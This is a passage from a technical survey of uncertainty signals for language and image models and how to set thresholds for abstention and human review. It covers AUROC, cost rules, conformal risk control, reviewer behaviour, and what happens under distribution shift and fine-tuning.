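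Papamarkou and colleagues are more doubtful and consider fully Bayesian language models infeasible in realistic systems. They would leave the language model unchanged and put the Bayesian reasoning in a separate program that decides when to call a tool, ask a question or refer a case to a person. That program would still need signals from the model, but it could learn from past results how much weight to give each one.

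### Cheaper signals

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, rate MC dropout as needing little compute in training but a lot in use, and ensembles as needing a lot in both. A network's ordinary output probability needs little in either, but they call it misleading. Temperature scaling can correct its general overconfidence, but not a confident mistake on a particular question.

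Two other alternatives leave the weights unchanged. Semantic entropy compares sampled answers by meaning. This addresses a problem Papamarkou and colleagues describe, in which a model's uncertainty is high about the next word but low about the meaning, or the reverse. A trained probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden vectors to predict whether the answer is right. Its developer has to train it on answers already marked right or wrong.

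| Signal | Cost for each answer | Access needed | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability with temperature scaling | One pass, after fitting one number on marked answers | Output scores | Close to dropout on one of two image classifier designs |
| Summed log-likelihood | One pass | Token probabilities | AUROC 0.794 on MATH500 |
| TokUR, summed total uncertainty | Two noisy networks at every token | Weights | AUROC 0.806 on the same MATH500 answers |
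| Ten answers by temperature sampling | Ten written answers | Text | AUROC 0.716 on GSM8K |
| Ten answers with activation noise as well | Ten written answers | Activations | AUROC 0.761 on GSM8K with the same model |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a comparison of their meanings | Text | AUROC 0.757 and 0.56 on TriviaQA in two studies |
| P(True) | One short extra question | Token probabilities | Average AUROC 0.69 on TriviaQA |
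| Trained probe | One pass, after training on marked answers | Hidden vectors | No figure on these tests |
| Adapter ensemble | One pass for each adapter, after several fine-tunings | Weights | Tested for exploration, not for finding errors |
| Deep ensemble | One pass for each network, after several full trainings | Training data and weights | Better than dropout with equal passes on image classifiers |

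The AUROCs come from different models and use different definitions of an error, so the only close comparisons are between the two MATH500 scores and between the two GSM8K scores. Weight noise scores slightly higher in both pairs. An operator can run a wider comparison with LM-Polygraph, an open-source library that applies many uncertainty scores to the same language model answers.

When a model writes no steps, semantic entropy and other scores based on temperature sampling add little to what one pass already provides. A probe can read a latent reasoning model's hidden chain directly in one pass, so it is the most natural alternative to weight noise for these models. But the probe may learn to recognise hard topics instead of faulty reasoning, so the evaluator should test both methods on right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

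## Setting the threshold for abstention or human review

An overseer has to decide how high an answer's score must be before a human reviews it. Because the size of the spread depends on the noise setting, the cut-off has to be based on model answers that someone has checked.

### Choosing on one set of cases and measuring on another

The overseer first collects cases like those the model will handle in use and has someone mark the model's answers right or wrong. The operator scores each answer with the same model, prompt, noise strength and number of passes that will be used later. The overseer then splits the cases at random, chooses a cut-off on one part, and applies it unchanged to the other. The second part gives the error rate among accepted answers and the number of answers reviewers will have to check. The first part would make the cut-off look better than it is, because the overseer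 picked the one that happened to do well there.

Errors are usually scarce. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 marked answers contain about 50 errors, or 25 in each half. A rule that catches 12 of those 25 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 67%. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, had this problem with GPT-4o, which made few mistakes on their 130 prompts. Disagreement among five sampled answers, without weight noise, had an AUROC of 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.77.

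Using only five runs also limits the choice of cut-off, because five answers can split in only seven ways, from unanimous to all different. NoisyCoconut ran Qwen five times per question, so an overseer counting votes for the top answer could have referred 12%, 26% or 43% of the GSM8K questions for review, but no share in between. A score like TokUR's, which adds up small differences in probability, doesn't have this problem.

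In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) set the uncertainty cut-off using only correct answers, because errors in the labelled cases may not resemble errors in use. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 10%, and set the cut-off so that this share of correct answers lies above it. They then report both the accuracy among accepted answers and the share accepted, since a system can improve either figure by worsening the other. On ImageNet photographs, a 10% false-alarm rate raised accuracy from 74% to between 82% and 85%, with about 80% of the images accepted. MC dropout did no better in this test than the network's ordinary output.

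### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $C_r$ the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs $pC_e$ on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, reviewing costs $C_r$. The overseer should therefore review when

$$p\,C_e > C_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs 50 and a review costs 2, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 4%. Reviewing 1,000 answers with a 3% chance of error each would cost 2,000 and prevent 1,500 in error costs. At 6%, it would prevent 3,000. If the model abstains and nobody takes over, $C_r$ is the cost of leaving the question unanswered. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this trade-off between errors and rejections to Chow (1970).

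The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If a score doubles every probability, answers with a 3% chance of error appear to have 6%, and the overseer pays for reviews that cost more than they save. To apply the rule to a spread in nats, the overseer has to sort the marked answers into bands by spread and find the band where the error rate passes 4%. The average error rate of all answers above the cut-off is the wrong figure to use, because it can be 20% even when the answers just above the cut-off are wrong only 2% of the time, and reviewing those would lose money.

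A fixed review budget needs only a good ranking. If experts have time for 500 answers out of 10,000, the overseer sends them the 500 with the highest scores, whatever scale the scores are on. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer to avoid costs because people often can't state them, and give the example of disengaging a car's autopilot. A fixed budget, however, may be too large in a week of easy questions and far too small in a week of hard ones.

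### From an AUROC to a workload

An AUROC doesn't tell an overseer how many errors a given cut-off will catch. To work that out, one has to assume something about the shape of the scores. A common assumption is that right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores of equal width, with the wrong ones centred higher. If the centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, the difference between a random wrong score and a random right one has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

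$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An AUROC of 0.80 means that $d$ is 1.19.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and the overseer is willing to flag 10% of the right answers for review. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of the right answers, but only 0.09 above the average score of the wrong ones. About 46% of the wrong answers score above it, so review catches 232 errors but also covers 950 right answers. The other 268 errors are among the 8,818 accepted answers, so 3.0% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5.0% without review.

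With the same number of false alarms, other AUROCs would give these results:

| AUROC | Errors caught, out of 500 | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89 | 4.6% |
| 0.70 | 147 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 232 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 351 | 1.7% |

On this scale, raising the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761, as activation noise did for Llama 2 on GSM8K, would catch about 195 errors instead of 159. That gain is worthwhile if enough compute is available for the runs, but most errors would still be missed.

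The 10% false-alarm rate was arbitrary. Under the same assumptions, an answer at that cut-off has about an 11% chance of being wrong. If a missed error costs 50 and a review costs 2, review is worthwhile once that chance reaches 4%, so the overseer should refer many more answers for review.

| Rule, with an AUROC of 0.80 | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted answers | Total cost |
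|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 25,000 |
| Allow 10% false alarms | 1,182 | 232 | 3.0% | 15,800 |
| Review above a 4% chance of error | 3,671 | 393 | 1.7% | 12,700 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 500 | – | 20,000 |

Real scores may have a very different shape. Suppose 60% of the wrong answers score above every right answer, while the other 40% have the same scores as right answers because every pass gave the same wrong answer. The AUROC is again 0.80. Review now catches 300 errors with no false alarms, but flagging each further 10% of the right answers catches only 20 more errors. This shape is quite plausible with weight noise. An overseer should therefore plot the errors caught against the reviews needed on the marked cases, and use the normal calculation only for rough planning.

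### Dropout and retinal photographs

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known trial of using dropout to decide which cases to refer to a person. The researchers trained image classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across MC dropout passes and flagged the most uncertain photographs for a doctor.

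On 53,576 test images, referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, compared with about 87% for random referral. The network was wrong on about 13% of all images, and at most 8 of those 13 percentage points remained among the accepted images. The referred fifth therefore contained at least about 38% of the errors.

Leibig and colleagues also measured the network's AUROC for separating diseased from healthy eyes among the retained images. This AUROC does not measure how well the network's errors were detected.

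| Test images and task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild disease or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate disease or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild disease or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate disease or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The gains on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, are encouraging because the training images came from the Kaggle collection. The referrals also made some medical sense. With the cut-off at a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the accepted images.

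In this study dropout clearly beat the network's ordinary output. For mild disease, using the ordinary output to choose which images to refer was even worse than choosing at random, at referral rates up to about 30%. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested everyday photographs and found the two scores almost equal on the CIFAR sets, but the ordinary output did better on ImageNet. With 60% of ImageNet images accepted, the error rate was 10% using the ordinary output and more than 20% using dropout. One likely reason for the different results is that Geifman and El-Yaniv applied dropout only in the last fully connected layer, whereas Leibig and colleagues trained their networks with dropout after every convolutional layer.

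Leibig and colleagues also found that choosing referrals by the entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well as choosing them by the standard deviation. The benefit may therefore have come from averaging many passes rather than from measuring their disagreement. The accuracy figures cover only the images that were not referred, so they don't show how well doctors would have diagnosed the rest.

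### What a finite sample can guarantee

Suppose the overseer fixes a cut-off, then checks 300 accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases would be $(1-r)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

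This bound doesn't hold if the overseer tries many cut-offs and keeps one that happened to show no errors. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, each is allowed a 0.25% chance, and supporting the 1% bound requires about 600 accepted answers without an error.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. The user sets a target error rate $\alpha$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ of exceeding it. For each of $K$ cut-offs fixed in advance, the program computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, with at most a $\delta/K$ chance that the true rate exceeds the bound. It then chooses the most permissive cut-off whose bound is at or below $\alpha$, or reports that the target is unattainable if there is none. The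 method needs only a score that ranks answers, so it would work with weight noise, although Dong and Shinnou tested it with semantic entropy from ten sampled answers.

On questions about everyday knowledge, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was wrong 21% of the time. With a target error rate of 10%, the procedure accepted 77% of its answers, and 9.2% of those were wrong. With a 5% target, it accepted 57%, and 4.3% of those were wrong. For a Vicuna model that was wrong 41% of the time, the procedure found no cut-off for the 5% target in any of 100 random splits of the data.

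Two details weaken the guarantee in practice. The theorem for a fixed grid doesn't cover the experiments, which used the observed scores as cut-offs and tested each at the full $\delta$. The theorem also counts it as a success when the procedure reports that the target is "unattainable". For a larger Vicuna model, the procedure found a cut-off for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. An overseer who keeps drawing new samples until the procedure finds a cut-off will tend to get one that is too lenient.

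No procedure can rescue a model that is wrong too often without refusing many of its answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the model's overall error rate is $\mu$ and the target among accepted answers is $\alpha$, the share refused must be at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

To cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, the overseer must refuse at least 4% of the answers, even with a perfect ranking. With an AUROC of 0.80 and the normal score distributions assumed earlier, it would have to refuse about 60%. Cut-offs chosen by rule of thumb, without any bound, missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of the settings Kotte tried.

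### Conformal risk control

A different kind of guarantee comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For abstention, the loss on a case is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With $n$ marked cases, the overseer chooses the most permissive cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{(\text{wrong answers accepted}) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 cases and a target of 3%, the cut-off may let through at most 29 wrong answers. The calculation adds 1 to that count because the next case could also be an error. The chance that the next case is both accepted and wrong is then at most 3%, averaged over the samples of marked cases the overseer might have drawn.

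The proof assumes that the marked cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The next case is then as likely as any of the others to be one that the threshold fails to flag. If the overseer marked only last year's questions, or only answers that users had complained about, the assumption fails, and the guarantee may not hold when the inputs change. Random noise in the passes doesn't violate the assumption, as long as the operator draws the noise the same way for marked and future cases.

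The loss must also never increase as the cut-off gets stricter. The number of accepted wrong answers meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted answers doesn't, because refusing a right answer raises that rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the risk can exceed the target by almost any amount.

The conformal guarantee limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions, and that share can be low even when the error rate among accepted answers is much higher. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and the score is a random number. Accepting one answer in five meets a 1% target, but 5% of the accepted answers are still wrong. Meeting a conformal target is therefore not evidence that the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

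Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to models that reason within a fixed token limit. They scored each answer by its most surprising tokens, using a single run and no weight noise. On a hard set of mathematics problems, wrong submissions by a model with 8 billion weights fell from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%, below the target of 6.5%. But the model then submitted right answers to only about 17% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its submissions were wrong. An overseer who acts on individual answers would want the kind of bound that Dong and Shinnou use.

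Both kinds of guarantee depend on how the answers are marked. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. The usual automatic check runs the query on one database and compares the result with the expected one, so some wrong queries pass because they happen to return the right result. When human experts judged the answers, a system with a nominal risk of 10% under that check had risks of 20.0% and 17.2% with two models. Dong and Shinnou's results for open-ended trivia questions have a similar weakness, because an answer counted as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference.

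### What reviewers do with a referred answer

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer always corrects a referred case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians behave when a system abstains. They gave 259 clinicians written descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to choose treatments. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI model made a separate prediction for each condition.

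The comparison covers the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction, and the AI got nearly all of these wrong. Clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, and seeing the wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. When the system instead displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician, accuracy partly recovered. But clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so an uncertainty score computed without them would have withheld fewer of the wrong predictions.

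The mix of referred cases also affects how accurately people review them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, using images that an automatic system had referred. People who saw a very lopsided mix were less accurate than those who saw a more even one, and their extra mistakes were on the more common type. Pesenti and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt correct judgments when the same answer keeps coming up.

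Referral by confidence tends to give reviewers an unrepresentative mix of cases. On chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung was rare in the training data, the least confident 10% sent to a human included 48% of the collapsed lungs. In the worked example with 10% false alarms, about 80% of the referred answers are right. A reviewer who assumes that every flag marks a mistake may start changing right answers. It therefore seems sensible to tell reviewers how often flagged answers are wrong, although neither study tested this.

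Deciding whether to show reviewers the model's answer is harder. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which seeing the model's prediction shifted people's judgment towards it. This effect could be stronger when the reasoning is hidden, because reviewers have no working to check. Reviewers would avoid it by solving the problem before seeing the model's answer, but this takes longer.

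An overseer can include these failures in the cost rule. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of the wrong answers and spoil a share $b$ of the right ones, a review is worthwhile when

$$p\,(1-m)\,C_e > C_r + (1-p)\,b\,C_e$$

A referral is worth less when reviewers make mistakes, so the cut-off should be higher. If a wrong answer costs 50 and a review costs 2, the cut-off is a 4% chance of error with perfect reviewers. It rises to 7.3% if reviewers miss 20% of errors and make 2% of right answers wrong. In the worked example, the overseer should then refer about 1,960 answers instead of 3,671.

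## What happens when the inputs change

An overseer sets a cut-off using graded answers, then applies it to ungraded ones. The two groups can differ because people start asking about a new subject, such as law when the graded answers were about school science, or bring harder problems of a familiar kind. They can also differ when the questions stay the same but the developer fine-tunes, compresses or retrains the model.

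On an unfamiliar subject, a useful score should rise if the model makes more errors and stay the same if it doesn't. A score that rises anyway would make experts waste time checking right answers. On harder problems, the score should be higher on average but still separate right answers to those problems from wrong ones. After a change to the model, a given score should correspond to the same chance of error as before. The theory of weight noise doesn't guarantee any of this, so tests are needed to show whether the score behaves this way.

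### Distorted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, at five levels of severity. They trained the dropout networks with dropout and ran each image through them 128 times. The ensembles had ten members. The researchers fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on undistorted images.

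The table shows the calibration error on the distorted test sets. A quarter of the sets had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
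| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

At the median, dropout did about as well as an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and much better than a single network. At the upper quartile, it was only slightly better than temperature scaling, which needs only one forward pass. Dropout in the last layer alone gave no protection on CIFAR-10, so an operator who limits the noise to the end of the network to save computation may lose the benefit under shift.

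Better calibration didn't always mean better predictions. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and lower is better. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the median score was 0.754 for dropout, 0.733 for a single network and 0.667 for an ensemble.

The methods did worse on inputs that belonged to none of the classes they were trained on. When Ovadia and colleagues gave their digit classifiers pictures of letters, most methods returned confident answers. They also trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but even when their confidence was at least 0.9, they were right less than 65% of the time.

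All of these figures describe the averaged probabilities. They don't show whether the disagreement between passes would have warned an overseer any better.

### Eyes photographed in another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, directly tested referral on the eye disease that Leibig and colleagues had studied. They trained classifiers on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, where clinics used different equipment and served a different population. Each method ranked the photographs by total entropy and referred the most uncertain ones to a hypothetical expert. Dropout used five passes per image.

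If the ranking works, most of the errors should be in the half that the expert sees. The reported accuracies imply these shares:

| Method | Errors in the referred half, US photographs | Errors in the referred half, Indian photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82% | 55% |
| MC dropout | 86% | 55% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 86% | 70% |
| Learned Gaussian noise on each weight | 81% | 75% |

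Referring half the photographs at random would catch 50% of the errors. On the Indian photographs, dropout caught barely more than that and did no better than a single network without noise. Learned Gaussian noise, another form of weight-noise sampling, caught the smallest share of errors on the familiar data but the largest on the Indian photographs, so the methods' ranking on familiar data did not predict their ranking on the new data.

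With no referrals, the dropout network separated diseased eyes from healthy ones with an AUROC, the usual measure of diagnostic quality, of 0.914 on the US photographs and 0.940 on the Indian ones. A hospital that looked only at this measure would have concluded that the system worked well in both countries. But when the 70% most uncertain Indian photographs went to the expert, the AUROC on the rest fell to 0.653. Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods referral by uncertainty actively hurt performance. That is too strong for dropout, because its accuracy on the retained photographs rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%. Accuracy can rise while AUROC falls if most of the retained eyes are healthy and the few diseased ones are cases that the network confidently missed, which are the worst errors for a patient.

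Results were much better when the change was in disease severity. The researchers trained networks on US photographs showing at most moderate disease, then tested them on 3,524 severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as more photographs went to the expert. With dropout, it reached 100% when about 50% were referred, nearly 20 percentage points sooner than with the single network. One plausible reason is that many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of signs the network had already learned, whereas a new camera can change an image in ways unrelated to disease.

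### Why a better posterior can give worse answers

Sampling the posterior accurately can make predictions less accurate on distorted images, even though it should help if dropout fails because it approximates the posterior badly. When researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a CIFAR-10 network, the averaged prediction beat ordinary training by more than 5 percentage points on normal test images. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

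Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, worked out why. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Their simplest example uses handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero. A unit $j$ in the first layer computes

$$z_j = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i x^i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr)$$

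where $x^i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight, $b_j$ the bias and $\phi$ a fixed function. If pixel $k$ is zero in every training image, $w_{kj}$ never affects a prediction, so the data contain no evidence about it. With a prior that treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is simply the prior:

$$p(w_{kj} \mid D) = p(w_{kj})$$

Every sampled network therefore has random weights on the corner pixels. These do no harm until an image has corners that aren't black. Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 1. Their combined contribution to the unit is random, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25}$, or 5, which can far outweigh the digit's contribution. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the corners have almost no effect on the network's output.

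The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, even if no single input is. Added noise tends to break such regularities, while rotating or shifting an image tends to preserve them, and noise did reduce the sampled networks' accuracy the most. Izmailov and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with a prior that is narrow in the directions where the training inputs don't vary, though the sampled networks were still less accurate than ordinarily trained ones when the images' contrast was altered.

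Deep ensembles and MC dropout largely avoid this loss of accuracy because both start from ordinary training, which leaves the unused weights close to zero. Dropout can only keep them there or set them to exactly zero. The averaged answer stays accurate, but the networks can't warn an overseer by disagreeing about an input feature that they all ignore. Random weights would at least make them disagree. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether disagreement gave a useful warning. A method such as TokUR, which takes its answer from the undisturbed model and uses noise only for the uncertainty score, could in principle provide the warning without losing accuracy. But TokUR's noise is equally strong for familiar and unfamiliar directions of a layer's input, so it isn't designed to exploit this effect.

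### Language models on unfamiliar questions

The closest evidence for language models comes from adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) collects results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The model was then tested on ARC, which has other school science questions, and on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU. All three datasets contain multiple-choice questions that such models usually answer in a single token, so there is no written reasoning for an overseer to read.

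The comparison includes Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), and the method from *BLoB* (2024). Like BLoB, Bayesian-LoRA learns its noise during fine-tuning, but it draws the noise from a more flexible distribution, controlled by a small random matrix for each half of the adapter. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, averaged over the two ARC sets and over the four MMLU subjects.

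| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| MC dropout | 8.8 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 5.4 | 18.1 | 34.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapted layers | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

MC dropout made almost no difference anywhere. On the MMLU subjects, the model with dropout was right about 42% of the time, and its average confidence was about 77% if nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. An overseer who trusted those probabilities would accept many wrong answers.

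The two Laplace versions differed by 2 points on familiar questions but by 17 on the MMLU subjects. This agrees with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that, for dropout on CIFAR-10, confining the noise to the last layer left the model overconfident once the inputs changed.

Lin and colleagues argue that temperature scaling learns a fixed correction that stops fitting under a large shift, while noise learned in training works better. Their figures only partly support this. BLoB also learns its noise in training, and its error grew from 3.8 to 19.2 points, slightly worse than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't change which option has the highest probability, yet its accuracy on engineering is 44.4% and the ordinary adapter's is 41.2%, so the two results must come from different training runs. Temperature scaling's error on the MMLU subjects varied between runs with a standard deviation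 of 5 or 6 points, so Bayesian-LoRA's lead of 2 points over Laplace-LoRA and 3 over temperature scaling could well disappear in a repeat. Bayesian-LoRA's training also used label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities by itself and may explain some of the lead.

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) limit the noise so that it changes the model's loss on an "anchor" set of familiar examples by no more than about 0.3%. This limit doesn't control how far the noisy passes will diverge on an unfamiliar question, such as one about law.

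Another reason for caution about these tests is that fine-tuning barely improves a modern model on many of the usual question sets, as Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. On the harder ARC set, an ordinary adapter raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. The adapter learned almost nothing there, so a distribution over its weights carries little information, and the Bayesian method becomes a compute-intensive way to correct the model's confidence. On OpenBookQA, they found temperature scaling competitive with both BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization across a range of model sizes.

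The proposed replacement includes puzzles about logic circuits, on which fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. A program can present the same circuit as a diagram made of text characters or as a formula, so a researcher can train a model on one form and test it on the other. Both forms require the same reasoning. The score should rise only if the model handles the new form badly, because a rise when it does well would give overseers unnecessary work.

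None of these calibration figures gives the AUROC for finding wrong answers. The spread might still rank answers well on unfamiliar subjects, and an overseer with a fixed review budget would need to test that separately.

### Harder problems of the same kind

Zhang and colleagues tested TokUR on mathematics problems of varying difficulty. They graded each problem by how often a Qwen model with 3 billion weights failed it in ten attempts, from level 0 (never) to level 10 (always), and took 500 problems from each level. The small Llama model then attempted each problem once, and they scored its solutions.

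Average uncertainty scores rose with difficulty, as they should, so with a fixed cut-off, more answers would go to review when the questions were harder. Within every difficulty level, wrong answers also had higher average scores than right ones. Problems in a level are about equally hard, so this is some evidence that the score reflects more than difficulty, although wrong solutions may also have been longer, which could explain the difference.

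But the AUROC tended to fall as the problems got harder, especially at levels 7 to 9. The overseer would know that a batch was difficult but be less able to tell which answers in it to doubt. Most answers at these levels are probably wrong, so the overseer might stop using the model for problems this hard, and the average score is enough to make that decision.

At level 10 the AUROC rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues think this is misleading and attribute it to the imbalance between right and wrong answers, since nearly all are wrong and the model is consistently uncertain. Imbalance alone doesn't raise an AUROC, which compares pairs of right and wrong answers, but it does make the estimate noisier. If only 10 of the 500 answers were right and the true AUROC was 0.70, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.07, so a small rise could easily be chance. The few right answers may also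 be unusual, for instance if the Llama model could use a method that the Qwen model couldn't.

### When the model itself changes

Developers often fine-tune and replace models, which can make the old cut-off stop working even if the questions stay the same. Lin and colleagues describe pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated and say that fine-tuning for a particular field often makes them overconfident.

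Samplawski and colleagues found that the effect can be large. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, from 50.2% to 51.3%, but the average negative log-likelihood of the right answer rose from 1.75 to 4.76. This means the typical probability assigned to the right answer fell from about 0.17 to less than 0.01, presumably because the fine-tuned model became very confident in its mistakes. On a small version of Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the log-likelihood got worse. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the decline in both cases.

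The spread can also change. Kirsch's digit classifiers disagreed less as their width increased, though their accuracy held steady. A noise strength that suits one model can severely degrade another. Compression also disturbs the weights by rounding them to fewer digits, so the operator can't assume that the same added noise will have the same effect afterwards.

### A cut-off that fails without any sign

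The earlier example had 10,000 answers, an AUROC of 0.80 and a cut-off that flagged 10% of the correct answers. Suppose the questions change and the model's errors rise from 500 to 1,500, but the overseer keeps the same cut-off.

| What happens to the scores | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,182 | 232 | 3.0% |
| The 1,000 new errors score like right answers | 1,182 | 332 | 13.2% |
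| The new errors score like the old ones | 1,545 | 695 | 9.5% |
| The new errors score like the old ones, and every score rises by one standard deviation | 4,535 | 1,227 | 5.0% |

If the new errors have the same scores as right answers, the spread doesn't change. Experts still review 1,182 answers a week, but the errors that reach users rise from 268 to 1,168. At a cost of 50 per error and 2 per review, the total rises from 15,800 to about 60,800. The only clue is that 28% of the reviewed answers are now wrong instead of 20%, which a busy team could put down to chance.

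Dropout did little better than chance on the Indian photographs, where the half of the cases it referred contained hardly more than half the errors. The same failure appeared in curve fitting, where Djupskås and colleagues found intervals that did not widen across a gap in their data.

If the new errors score like the old ones, the experts' workload grows by about a third, but the error rate among accepted answers still triples. A fixed cut-off catches the same share of errors, so more get through as the total rises. This increase can be limited only if all the scores rise with the error rate, and the experts then have to review almost four times as many answers.

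### Remedies

After any change to the model, the operator has to reset the noise, and then the overseer should mark a new set of answers and choose the cut-off again. Training-Free Bayesianization makes resetting the noise easy for an adapter, because its search can run on the model's own answers without anyone marking them. Marking the new set is quick when the questions have known answers, because a program can do it. If the questions have changed as well, the marked set should include some of the new kind. Band and colleagues distinguish between developers who can get a few cases from the new population and those who don't know what is coming, and only the first group can recalibrate in advance.

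When the overseer knows how the mix of questions has changed, reweighting can adapt the conformal guarantee, which otherwise requires the marked cases and the next one to be exchangeable. Each marked case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

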